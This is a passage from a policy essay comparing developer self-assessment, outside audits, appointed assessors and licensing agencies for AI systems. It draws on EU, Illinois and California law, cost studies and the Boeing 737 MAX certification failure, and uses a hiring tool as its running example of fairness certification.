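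| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can still miss | Cost | Feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, reads selected documents and interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Spends months with partial access to model internals, repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
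| 3, high | Monitors the company for years with full access to its models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Adds hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An audit at either level is unlikely to expose a company that tries to deceive its auditor. Their sample conclusion for a three-week level 1 evaluation is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A hurried customer could easily read this as proof that the system cannot reliably assist with them.

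The levels would be useful on ethics certificates too. Two certifiers could both pass the hiring tool, one after reading the company's own test report and the other after running thousands of applications through the tool. Unless the certificates state how thoroughly each certifier examined the tool, they will appear equivalent.

An audit result can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each result to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or be downgraded when these change materially. But there is no consensus yet on what counts as a material change.

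### Keeping the auditor independent

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting. A company's internal audit department would not count as independent.

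Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees may threaten the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues think this limit may have to be higher for firms that specialise in frontier AI, because they have so few possible clients. A higher limit would weaken the safeguard for the auditors that most need it.

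They agree that payment must not depend on the result, but an auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. They suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead, but they don't yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well each works. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. At the lower levels, which they considered achievable soonest, the developer could still be paying its own auditor.

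A new body modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, to see whether the two agree.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois will try a version of this in 2028, when the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) begins to require independent safety audits of frontier AI. The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

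Every year, such a developer must hire a third-party auditor with demonstrated competence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the unredacted materials it reasonably needs, although the developer can make it read them on site and restrict note-taking. Its signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

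The audit is more limited than this may suggest. The developer must publish a "framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but lets the developer set its own thresholds, so a company could get a good report by following a lax framework. The audit doesn't cover fairness, so an Illinois audit of the model behind the hiring tool would not show whether the tool is fair.

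The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted, detailed criteria for frontier AI. Two auditors could reasonably do quite different work. The public and the state authorities may struggle to see why the auditors' results differ, because the developer removes sensitive information from the copy of the report they receive.

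State lawmaker Daniel Didech says that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms can already perform the audits, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by local radio station Rewind 93.5. Brundage and colleagues put the specialised evaluation workforce at only a few hundred people. The accounting firms could add many more auditors, but they would still need people who understand frontier models.

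### What the developer still answers for

Under EU law, the provider of an AI system remains responsible for its compliance even after a notified body has certified it. The provider assumes this responsibility under Article 47 of the AI Act when it signs the EU declaration of conformity. It must also keep monitoring the system and correct any failures, and a market surveillance authority can still order a certified system off the market. These rules make it hard for a developer to treat any later harm as the certifier's problem, which critics of outsourcing worry will happen.

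The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable to compensate people when defective software injures them or damages their property, and having a certificate is not one of the defences. But the directive doesn't cover discrimination as such, so a woman whom the hiring tool unfairly ranked low would have to seek compensation mainly under discrimination law, usually from the employer.

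In Illinois the developer also remains responsible. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for example if a developer makes false statements or doesn't follow its own framework. Morrison Foerster notes that the law gives individuals no right to sue.

A certificate can still shift some responsibility in practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, one benefit of audits is that a business can use them to show that it took reasonable care when it adopted an AI system. The same evidence may make it harder for someone harmed by the system to prove negligence.

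Auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they audit, and one large lawsuit could ruin them, so they might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues would give legal protection to auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer can still be held liable. They are more sceptical of laws that would protect developers in return for being audited. They write that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing". A level 1 audit would be a poor basis for such protection because it takes most of what the company says at face value.

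## The case for assessment by the developer

Supporters of self-assessment think the people who built a system are often the best judges of it. An outside auditor learns much of what it knows about the system from them. A company that builds a hiring tool knows where its training data came from, which groups barely appear in the data and which fixes its engineers have already tried. If the tool starts to rank women lower during development, the company can correct the data that week, while a certifier would usually see the tool only once it was finished and expensive to change. The company can also repeat its tests on the day it retrains the tool.

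The rest of the argument is about certifiers, who have spent decades on lifts and pacemakers but have little practice in judging fairness.

### The Commission's reasons

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the draft AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems would assess those systems themselves, and authorities would strictly enforce the rules after sale. The Commission called this a reasonable solution because regulation was at an early stage, the industry was changing fast and expertise in auditing AI was "only now being accumulated". It also wanted to give notified bodies time to build capacity.

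Parliament and the Council kept this reasoning in the Act's preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 125*, professional certifiers' experience is in product safety, and systems outside product law pose different kinds of risk. The legislators therefore limited third-party assessment of those systems "at least in an initial phase".

This argument supports a delay in requiring outside assessment better than it supports a permanent exemption. If developers of hiring tools never have to use a notified body, notified bodies will get little practice with those tools. Their inexperience also doesn't show that developers are any better at this, since a software engineer may know as little about discrimination as a lift inspector does. The legislators did not apply the argument to face recognition, which also threatens rights.

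Industry groups repeated the point about capacity in the debate over the Omnibus. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, wrote that assessment bodies were neither clearly authorised nor equipped to take on the AI Act's obligations, and that those for medical devices were already under strain. But it was writing mainly about products that often need a notified body anyway. For those products, limited capacity is a reason to give notified bodies less extra work rather than to let manufacturers replace them.

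### capAI, a procedure for internal assessment

A company can assess itself much more thoroughly than Annex VI of the Act requires, and *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) sets out one way to do it. Most of the team worked at Oxford, where they had first studied cases of AI failing ethically, such as companies using customers' data without consent, according to the university's Saïd Business School.

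The main document is an internal review protocol, which follows the system through five stages. For the hiring tool, the work might look like this:

1. **Design.** The company writes down what the tool is for, which values it should respect and who is responsible for it. It would choose its measure of fairness here.
2. **Development.** It records where the data came from, whether it may use them and how well they represent the likely applicants.
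3. **Evaluation.** It tests the tool against the criteria it chose and decides whether to release it.
4. **Operation.** It monitors the rankings, handles complaints and reviews the tool again after updates.
5. **Retirement.** It plans how to withdraw the tool and what to do with the data.

The protocol is confidential, although a company could show it to a business partner or a court. Two shorter documents are for outsiders. The summary datasheet is for the EU's database of high-risk systems. The external scorecard covers the system's purpose, values, data and governance, and a company can choose to give it to customers and others. The law firm CMS's summary, *Complying with future AI regulations in Europe*, likens the scorecard to a "health check".

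An applicant who read the scorecard might learn that the company has a policy on bias, but probably wouldn't learn that the tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, because the detailed evidence stays in the protocol.

The entry for capAI in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes its assessment as independent, comparable, quantifiable and accountable. The procedure should help with accountability, because it requires a company to record who decided what. But a company that fills in the protocol itself will find it harder to claim independence, and two companies' results are comparable only if they use the same tests. An outside auditor could also work through the protocol, which would make the assessment independent but wouldn't ensure that different companies use the same tests.

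Two members of the capAI team, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, had already called for verifiable criteria and stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks, in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021).

### Sharing the work with an outside board

Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics as a service* that external auditors often examine only part of a system, arrive after it is in use and lack the access or computing power to assess it well. If a company outsources its ethics completely, they write, its staff may also become worse at noticing problems and feel less responsible for them. But they recognise that internal auditors have a conflict of interest.

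The name comes from cloud computing, where a provider can run the basic infrastructure while customers build their own software on it. Here an independent board supplies the ethical infrastructure.

| Task | Outside board | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical code | Develops the code in discussion with people the systems may affect | Defines what each principle means for a particular product |
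| Tools, such as bias tests | Approves a list | Chooses from the list and applies the tools |
| Product review | Sets the procedure | Asks whether this is the right system to build, whether it is building it properly and whether it still works properly in use |
| Records | Checks whether the company followed the procedure | Explains its decisions in public |
| Audit | Regularly audits the company's conduct as well as its products | Provides documents, data and code |

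The hiring company could still choose the measure of fairness that its tool passes, but it would have to defend that choice publicly. Under internal control, it can leave the explanation in its technical documentation.

The board would be only partly independent. Its members couldn't be employees of the company, but they would have to be close enough to it to understand its work, perhaps under non-disclosure agreements. Morley and colleagues don't say who would appoint and pay the members, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knew whether the model worked in practice. Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre, was trying out part of it with start-ups. Three of the six authors had worked there, and a fourth, Floridi, chaired its ethics board.

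### What outside assessment would cost

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000–7,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop, and that verification could add €3,000–7,500. The underlying calculations come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which reports much higher totals.

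They estimate that meeting the Act's five main requirements costs €29,277 per system. The Commission's lower figure covers only data, documentation and information for users (€10,780 together), minus about 36% for work companies would do anyway. The Commission treats human oversight as a cost for users and assumes that competent developers already pay for accuracy and robustness. None of these costs depends much on who does the assessment.

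The verification figure is more misleading. It covers only 1 to 2.5 days of a notified body reading the documentation, at €400 an hour. Renda and colleagues estimate that a full examination of one system costs €23,000, of which €4,800 is for the company's own paperwork and €18,200 is the notified body's fee. That fee includes 14 hours on the training data, but all 19 hours of testing are for human oversight, robustness and accuracy, so a careful test for bias would probably cost extra.

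If the hiring company retrained its tool every month and needed a full examination each time, the fees would come to €218,400 a year, more than the tool cost to build. This is a worst case, since a notified body can accept planned changes in advance. Still, developers who frequently update their software have good reason to worry about the fees.

Renda and colleagues also estimated the cost of the other main route, in which a notified body audits the company's quality management system and reviews the documentation for each product. The table regroups their estimates of the initial costs for a company with 100 employees, one product and no existing quality management system.

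| Item | Cost | Needed for self-assessment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting up and documenting quality management, including training | €84,900–164,900 | Yes |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 | Perhaps, as good practice |
| Documenting the product | €10,000–30,000 | Yes |
| Outside audits of both systems | €65,100–97,650 | No |
| Notified body's review of the product's documentation | €3,000–7,500 | No |
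| Total | €193,000–330,050 | |

The outside checks make up about a third of the total. After that, the company pays €71,400 a year, of which only €9,000 is for an outside audit and the rest is the salary of someone to look after the system.

Campaigners can easily blur this difference. In the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by the European Round Table for Industry, business groups cite a figure of €319,000 and attribute it to the Commission's impact assessment. The figure matches Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for a 50-person company that sets up quality management from scratch and then uses a notified body. The hiring company can skip the notified body, so its costs should be well below that.

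The estimates may still be too low. They leave out legal advice and the cost of waiting for a certificate before launch. Most experts at a workshop on the study also thought its wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The cost of waiting could be the strongest financial argument for self-assessment, because outside assessors have to find time for each product.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

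American aircraft manufacturers have long done certification work themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but since 2009 it has authorised Boeing to choose employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well and stay on Boeing's payroll. Around the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised roughly 1,500 of them.

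By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The delegated work came to include MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as working only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moving the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

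Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In its final report on the aircraft (2020), the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about the session, but none told the FAA.

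In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. The group let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals without knowing that the system now worked at low speeds. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

Supporters of self-assessment are right that developers know their own products best, and Boeing did know about the ten seconds. But the people who knew worked for a company that wanted to avoid costly simulator training for its customers' pilots. According to the House committee, 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded to a 2016 internal survey had perceived undue pressure. An outside certifier that relied on what Boeing chose to disclose might also have missed the problem.

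Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it and assign FAA advisers they can contact. It may not delegate work on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and managers face penalties if they interfere with the employees doing the checks. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still influence pay and furloughs.

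Internal control under the AI Act is looser than the system that failed at Boeing. The FAA had to approve the MAX before airlines could fly it, while nobody outside the hiring company has to approve its tool. The Act protects whistleblowers, but Annex VI doesn't require the company's assessor to be separate from the team that built the tool, or to have direct contact with a regulator.

### Fines and market surveillance

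Defenders of internal control reply that authorities can check afterwards and punish companies that assess themselves badly. Under the AI Act, fines for breaching the obligations on high-risk systems go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two.

The threat works only if companies think they are likely enough to be caught. Suppose the hiring company has a turnover of €10 million, which makes its maximum fine €300,000. Proper testing and correction of bias would cost €60,000. If the company thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €30,000, and skipping the work saves money. The chance would have to exceed one in five for the fine alone to justify the work. Lawsuits, lost customers or an order to withdraw the tool could justify it at a lower chance, but these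 also depend on somebody discovering the problem.

Faults are harder to detect in a hiring tool than in an aircraft. Two crashes in five months forced regulators to examine Boeing's MCAS flight-control software. A biased ranking causes no such visible event, and a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. An authority that waits for complaints will therefore miss many biased tools. To find them, it would have to select tools at random, obtain the data and run its own tests, with staff who understand both discrimination law and machine learning.

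In 2021 the European Commission expected supervision to require between 1 and 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what each country already had. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), member states' slowness in designating supervisory authorities was still a critical bottleneck. With one or two inspectors, a country could check that companies have their documents in order, but it could hardly retest many hiring, credit and education systems. If it hired enough people to retest them, it would be running a public assessment service that began only after the tools had gone on sale.

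## The case for public or publicly appointed assessors

An employer might distrust a hiring tool that its maker assessed, and distrust it nearly as much if the maker chose and paid the certifier. The usual suggestion is to involve the state, which could take one of three quite different roles. A public authority could examine systems itself and license those that pass, as medicines agencies do. It could instead appoint private assessors and supervise their work. Or the government could set the results it wants, license private firms to achieve them, and let developers choose among those firms. Supporters call this last arrangement a regulatory market.

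| | Licensing authority | Appointed assessor | Regulatory market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the assessor | The law, which names the authority | The authority | The developer, from the licensed firms |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees to the authority | Depends on the design | The developer |
| Who decides | The authority | The authority, or the assessor on its behalf | The private firm, under rules it wrote itself |
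| Who answers for a mistake | The authority | The assessor for its work, the authority for supervising it | The firm, which can lose its licence, and the government for the results it set |

Proposals often mix these arrangements. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that AI regulation should follow agencies like the FAA, with power to block a release. But he wanted a "qualified third party" to do the testing, according to *SB 813* (2026), a state bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. His proposal sounds like the first arrangement but could easily turn out to be the second or third, depending on who picks the tester.

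### An agency that licenses AI systems

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Most software would need no approval, but makers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms would have to show that their product is safe and effective for its intended use, and that they have taken measures against harmful misuse. The agency could attach conditions, for example by approving a self-driving system only for highways.

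Tutt drafted a sample standard for tools that screen job applicants. With 95% confidence, the favoured applicants must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. This is the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines with a requirement for statistical proof added, which can change whether a tool passes. The hiring tool that shortlists women at 70% of the men's rate fails. Suppose another tool shortlists 30% of 500 men and 27% of 500 women. The women's rate is 90% of the men's, but with so few applicants the true figure could plausibly be as low as 76%. If the maker has to prove that the tool meets the standard, it needs results for roughly 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

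Such an agency would also decide which measure of fairness to use, at least for licensing. Every maker would face the same test, chosen by a body with a public mandate.

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes presuming high-risk AI unlawful until its provider has justified it to a public authority. The provider would have to show that the system is accurate, secure and non-discriminatory, and that its purpose is legitimate. The authority could then allow face recognition for finding terrorists but refuse it for fining speeding drivers. It could also consider whether software should rank job applicants at all, which assessors under the AI Act can't do. This may be the best argument for a public body, since nobody has given private certifiers the authority to decide what society should permit. The paper also recommends publishing the justification,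 or at least a summary, so that outsiders could dispute it.

Malgieri and Pasquale also point out that bans after release can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, and some users who had come to depend on them were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that a check before release would have avoided this dilemma.

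They suggest funding the agency partly with fees from applicants, as the FDA does. A developer can't take its application to a more lenient agency, so its fee gives it less influence than a fee paid to a certifier might. But the agency still depends on the industry as a whole. Congress renews the FDA's drug fees every five years, along with review-speed targets that the FDA negotiates with drug companies.

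If the agency approves a system it should have refused, the person harmed may struggle to get compensation from anyone. Americans can rarely sue an agency over such a judgement, and approval can protect the manufacturer too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that the FDA had approved through its strictest procedure. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label that the FDA had approved. An AI licensing system would need a rule on whether approval blocks such claims, preferably written into the law that creates it.

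### Article 75(1e): the Commission appoints, the provider pays

Under the AI Act, a company that needs a notified body normally chooses its own. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, added an exception in Article 75(1e) for systems that the European Commission's AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own or a sister company's general-purpose model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

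If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the procedure is as follows:

1. The provider applies to the Commission.
2. The AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission has to entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf.
3. The provider pays the notified body directly.
4. If the notified body does the work inadequately, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect.

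Few systems will go through this procedure. When a company builds on its own model, the AI Office does not oversee AI related to regulated products, and providers of hiring, education and credit systems assess themselves. That leaves mostly biometric systems, such as emotion recognition software from a company that also makes the underlying chatbot model. Even those providers won't need the procedure once they can rely on harmonised standards. There is no experience with it yet. It would matter much more if the Commission extended the notified-body procedure to hiring, because it would then cover the large model developers' own hiring tools.

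Article 75(1e) should remove one important conflict of interest. A provider can't shop around for a lenient assessor, and a notified body doesn't risk losing a client's future business by refusing a certificate. Its next appointment depends on the Commission, which has reason to prefer careful work. But the article sets no rule, such as rotation or a lottery, for how the Commission must choose. If the Commission usually accepts the provider's suggestion, most of the benefit is lost.

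Other conflicts remain. The article doesn't fix the fee, so the notified body and the provider may negotiate over price, and therefore over how many days of testing it covers. A central fund could have prevented this, as in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that paid environmental auditors from a common pool and assigned their clients at random. A notified body may also hope for other work from the provider. A technology company that sells headsets or medical software picks its own notified body for those products, which gives a body that wants the business a reason not to annoy the company over its emotion recognition system.

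The AI Office also has a conflict of interest, since it is responsible for both the assessment before sale and enforcement afterwards. If a certified system turns out to discriminate, the office would have to investigate a product whose assessment it was responsible for. A national authority with well-founded suspicions can ask the office to act. The office must respond within four months, but it can decline if it gives reasons.

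Article 75(1e) also does not state whether the AI Office, which it makes "responsible", can overrule a notified body's verdict. The provider remains answerable for the system itself. The article contains no rule on compensation for a negligent assessment, and a victim who sued the Commission on the ground that the notified body had acted on its behalf would be making a new kind of claim.

### Regulatory markets

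Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed the third arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government decides what results regulation should achieve and requires developers to hire a licensed private regulator. These regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, set the technical requirements and check whether their clients meet them. If the clients don't achieve the results, government can suspend, restrict or revoke the regulator's licence.

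This gives the private firm more power than a certifier has, because it writes its own requirements instead of applying ones that usually come from somebody else. Suppose the government requires every hiring tool to shortlist women at a rate at least 80% of men's. One private regulator might test each new version before release, while another might install software that monitors the rankings as employers use the tool. The hiring company can choose whichever is cheaper or less disruptive. In theory this competition can't lower standards, because Hadfield and Clark let regulators compete on everything except how well they achieve the results the government requires.

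The government has to measure the results well enough to catch a lax regulator. If one in ten of a regulator's clients has a biased tool and the government retests ten tools at random, it will find no biased tools about a third of the time. Until someone notices, the lax regulator attracts more clients because it is cheaper to satisfy. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for harms that authorities can count, such as road accidents, than for bias that nobody sees without a test. The government also has to choose the measure of fairness, a decision that public bodies have so far been willing to leave to others.

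Revoking a licence could also be disruptive. If one firm oversees half the market, all its clients would need a new regulator at once, and the government might put up with poor work to avoid that.

People also use the language of markets more loosely. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes assurance providers in general as private regulators, and the market mechanisms it covers range from complete self-governance to government mandates with penalties. An unlicensed consultancy that audits a hiring tool may fall within that range, but it is not what Hadfield and Clark proposed.

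### California keeps the auditors and drops the rest

California's SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would have received immunity from civil claims for harm those systems caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). That immunity would have given developers a strong incentive to choose the least demanding certifier.

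Legislators took much out of the bill, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. They replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, and later dropped the presumption too. By June 2026 the bill provided for a state commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, and several AI safety groups supported that version, while technology trade associations opposed it. Legislators then removed the commission as well.

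California's governor signed a reduced version of the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Assessment is voluntary. A developer that wants an assessment chooses the organisation and pays it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The organisation reaches its own conclusion, but the developer can sell the system whatever that conclusion is. If someone later sues over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

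The law sets no results for AI systems to achieve and gives nobody the power to keep a system off the market. It resembles accreditation more than a regulatory market, because the state vouches for the auditor and expressly declines to endorse the system. Developers still choose and pay their own assessors, which is the conflict of interest that made people want public control. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

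Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its bill HB 797, which FastDemocracy lists as approved on 8 April 2026, orders a legislative commission to study whether the state should have a framework for such organisations. The report is due by 1 November 2026, according to the policy tracker PRIA.

### Expertise, delay and pressure

Governments struggle to hire people who understand both AI and discrimination law, and a licensing agency would need many of them. Tutt replies that one national agency could pool talent better than fifty states or ten specialised agencies. This is a good reason to prefer one agency to many, but pooling experts doesn't increase their number. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but makes them subject to the normal budget procedure, so the funding is not guaranteed.

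Appointing private assessors reduces the number of experts the state needs, but it still needs enough to repeat the assessors' tests. Otherwise, its supervisors would have to trust the assessors' reports, as the FAA relied on Boeing's employees and missed important problems with the 737 MAX.

Delay is a serious objection to licensing software that changes often. The FDA aims to decide on most standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. A company that retrains its hiring tool every month would have ten newer versions by then. An agency could approve some planned changes in advance. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people, but the licence would then come too late to protect the first million people a system affects.

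Supporters of licensing can reply that delay sometimes saves people. Tutt gives the example of thalidomide, a sedative that an American company applied to sell in 1960. The FDA held up approval for a year because the company's claims didn't match even cursory animal trials, and during that year evidence from other countries showed that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with disabilities worldwide, but only a handful in the United States, where the company had already given out tens of thousands of doses as an experiment. Bias in a hiring tool rarely comes to light through evidence from other countries, so an agency that merely took a long time over the paperwork would achieve little.

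Political pressure is a harder objection to answer. Governments want their own AI companies to succeed. They also use AI in policing and welfare, so a public assessor may have to judge a system that its own government bought. A public agency can also be easier for one official to shut down than a private certifier. Tutt's model of a well-designed agency was the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which he called "remarkably nimble, powerful, scalable, and effective". In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will, and in February 2025 an acting director told the staff to stop work.

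Industry can also capture an agency without help from politicians, through lobbying and superior knowledge. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, warns that an "FDA for AI" could create opportunities for capture and lead to "check-box certification" that distracts from enforcing existing law.

The AI Now Institute leaves open whether such an agency is a good idea. Tutt accepts that concentrating power invites capture, but expects scattered powers to lead more often to incoherence and inaction. He adds that two agencies with overlapping powers are harder to capture than one. Under Article 75(1e), a company that wanted a lenient assessment would likewise have to influence both the notified body and the Commission, unless the Commission accepts whatever the notified body reports.

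## The case against certifying ethics at all

A hiring tool's developer, a private certifier or a public agency could assess the tool and declare whether it meets ethical requirements. Some critics object to anyone making that declaration. They think courts and regulators should deal with tools that break discrimination law, and that nobody should certify a tool as fair or trustworthy.

Hardly anyone defends this position in full, and most of the critics below would rather repair certification than abolish it. But they raise three serious objections. A certificate presents a value choice as a technical result. In Europe, private standards bodies make many of these choices without a democratic mandate. And audits tend to become paperwork checks, which can make a company look more trustworthy than it is.

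### A value choice with a technical label

The hiring tool passes one measure of fairness and fails another, so anyone who certifies it as fair has chosen one measure over the other. Other ethical requirements involve similar choices. To test for ethnic bias, the company has to know the applicants' ethnicity or guess it from their names, and some applicants would rather keep it private. Letting recruiters easily overrule the ranking keeps people in control, but it also gives the recruiters' prejudices more influence. An assessor who approves the tool has accepted some balance between these aims, and an applicant who sees only the certificate can't tell what it was.

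The right balance also depends on who uses the tool. A faulty ranking does more damage at an employer with 40,000 applicants than at one with 40, because the smaller employer can read every application that the tool ranked low. A certifier who examines the tool before it goes on sale may not know which kind of employer will buy it.

With a precise standard, the choice would at least be made openly and apply to every company. Gornet finds that the AI standards instead repeat the ethics charters they were supposed to make precise. The European Commission says that, under its checklist for reviewing standards, a text must leave no room for arbitrary choices but must also avoid interpreting the law. The AI Act sets no measure of fairness, so drafters are arguably interpreting the Act if they pick one, but otherwise each company chooses its own. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts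 in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

Defenders of certification can reply that product safety involves value choices too. Suppose that stroke-detection software reads 1,000 brain scans, 50 of which show a stroke. At one setting it misses 5 strokes and raises 40 false alarms. At a more sensitive setting it misses 2 and raises 150. Somebody has to decide how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional stroke detected, and notified bodies still certify such software. Safety standards also protect some groups better than others. For decades, car makers ran most crash tests with a dummy the size of an average man, which gave them less reason to protect women.

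The comparison weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Doctors agree that missed strokes and false alarms are both bad, and disagree only about how to weigh them. People who disagree about fairness may not agree on what counts as harm. Someone who wants equal chances for equally qualified applicants may see nothing wrong with a tool that shortlists fewer women overall.

### Ethical disclosure by default

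Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a way around the problem in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). They describe three things that European standards bodies could do with a concept like fairness:

1. They could decide for themselves what fairness requires, although they lack the legitimacy to do so.
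2. They could write down whatever people already agree on. Laux and colleagues find that one major standards body has usually done this, but on fairness the agreement is so thin that developers or users would have to settle the hard questions later.
3. They could specify which tests a company must run and which results it must publish, and leave the judgement to people closer to where the system is used.

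They recommend the last option and call it "ethical disclosure by default". The hiring company would have to publish that its tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, that qualified men and women have equal chances, and how many applicants it tested. An employer and its staff could then decide whether the tool is acceptable for their own vacancies. In Germany, works councils already have a say over the criteria for selecting staff, including those set by an AI system.

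Certification fits this arrangement quite well. A certifier would confirm that the company ran the tests properly and reported the results honestly, without having to declare the tool fair. The requirement could also satisfy the Commission's checklist, because an assessor can check objectively whether the figures are present and correct.

The AI Act already requires providers to tell the organisations that use a high-risk system how well it performs for particular groups, but only "when appropriate", and they don't have to tell the public.

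Disclosure also involves a value choice, because the drafters must decide which groups and measures a company has to report. That choice is less drastic, since a standard can require several measures at once. A bigger problem is that the figures are often read by the employer, who has less at stake than the applicants. Unless the law also sets a minimum, a company could publish terrible results and go on selling the tool. Disclosure still answers most of the value-choice objection. The rest of the objection is a good reason to distrust any certificate that calls a system "fair" or "ethical" without stating the measure and the result.

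### Who writes the AI standards

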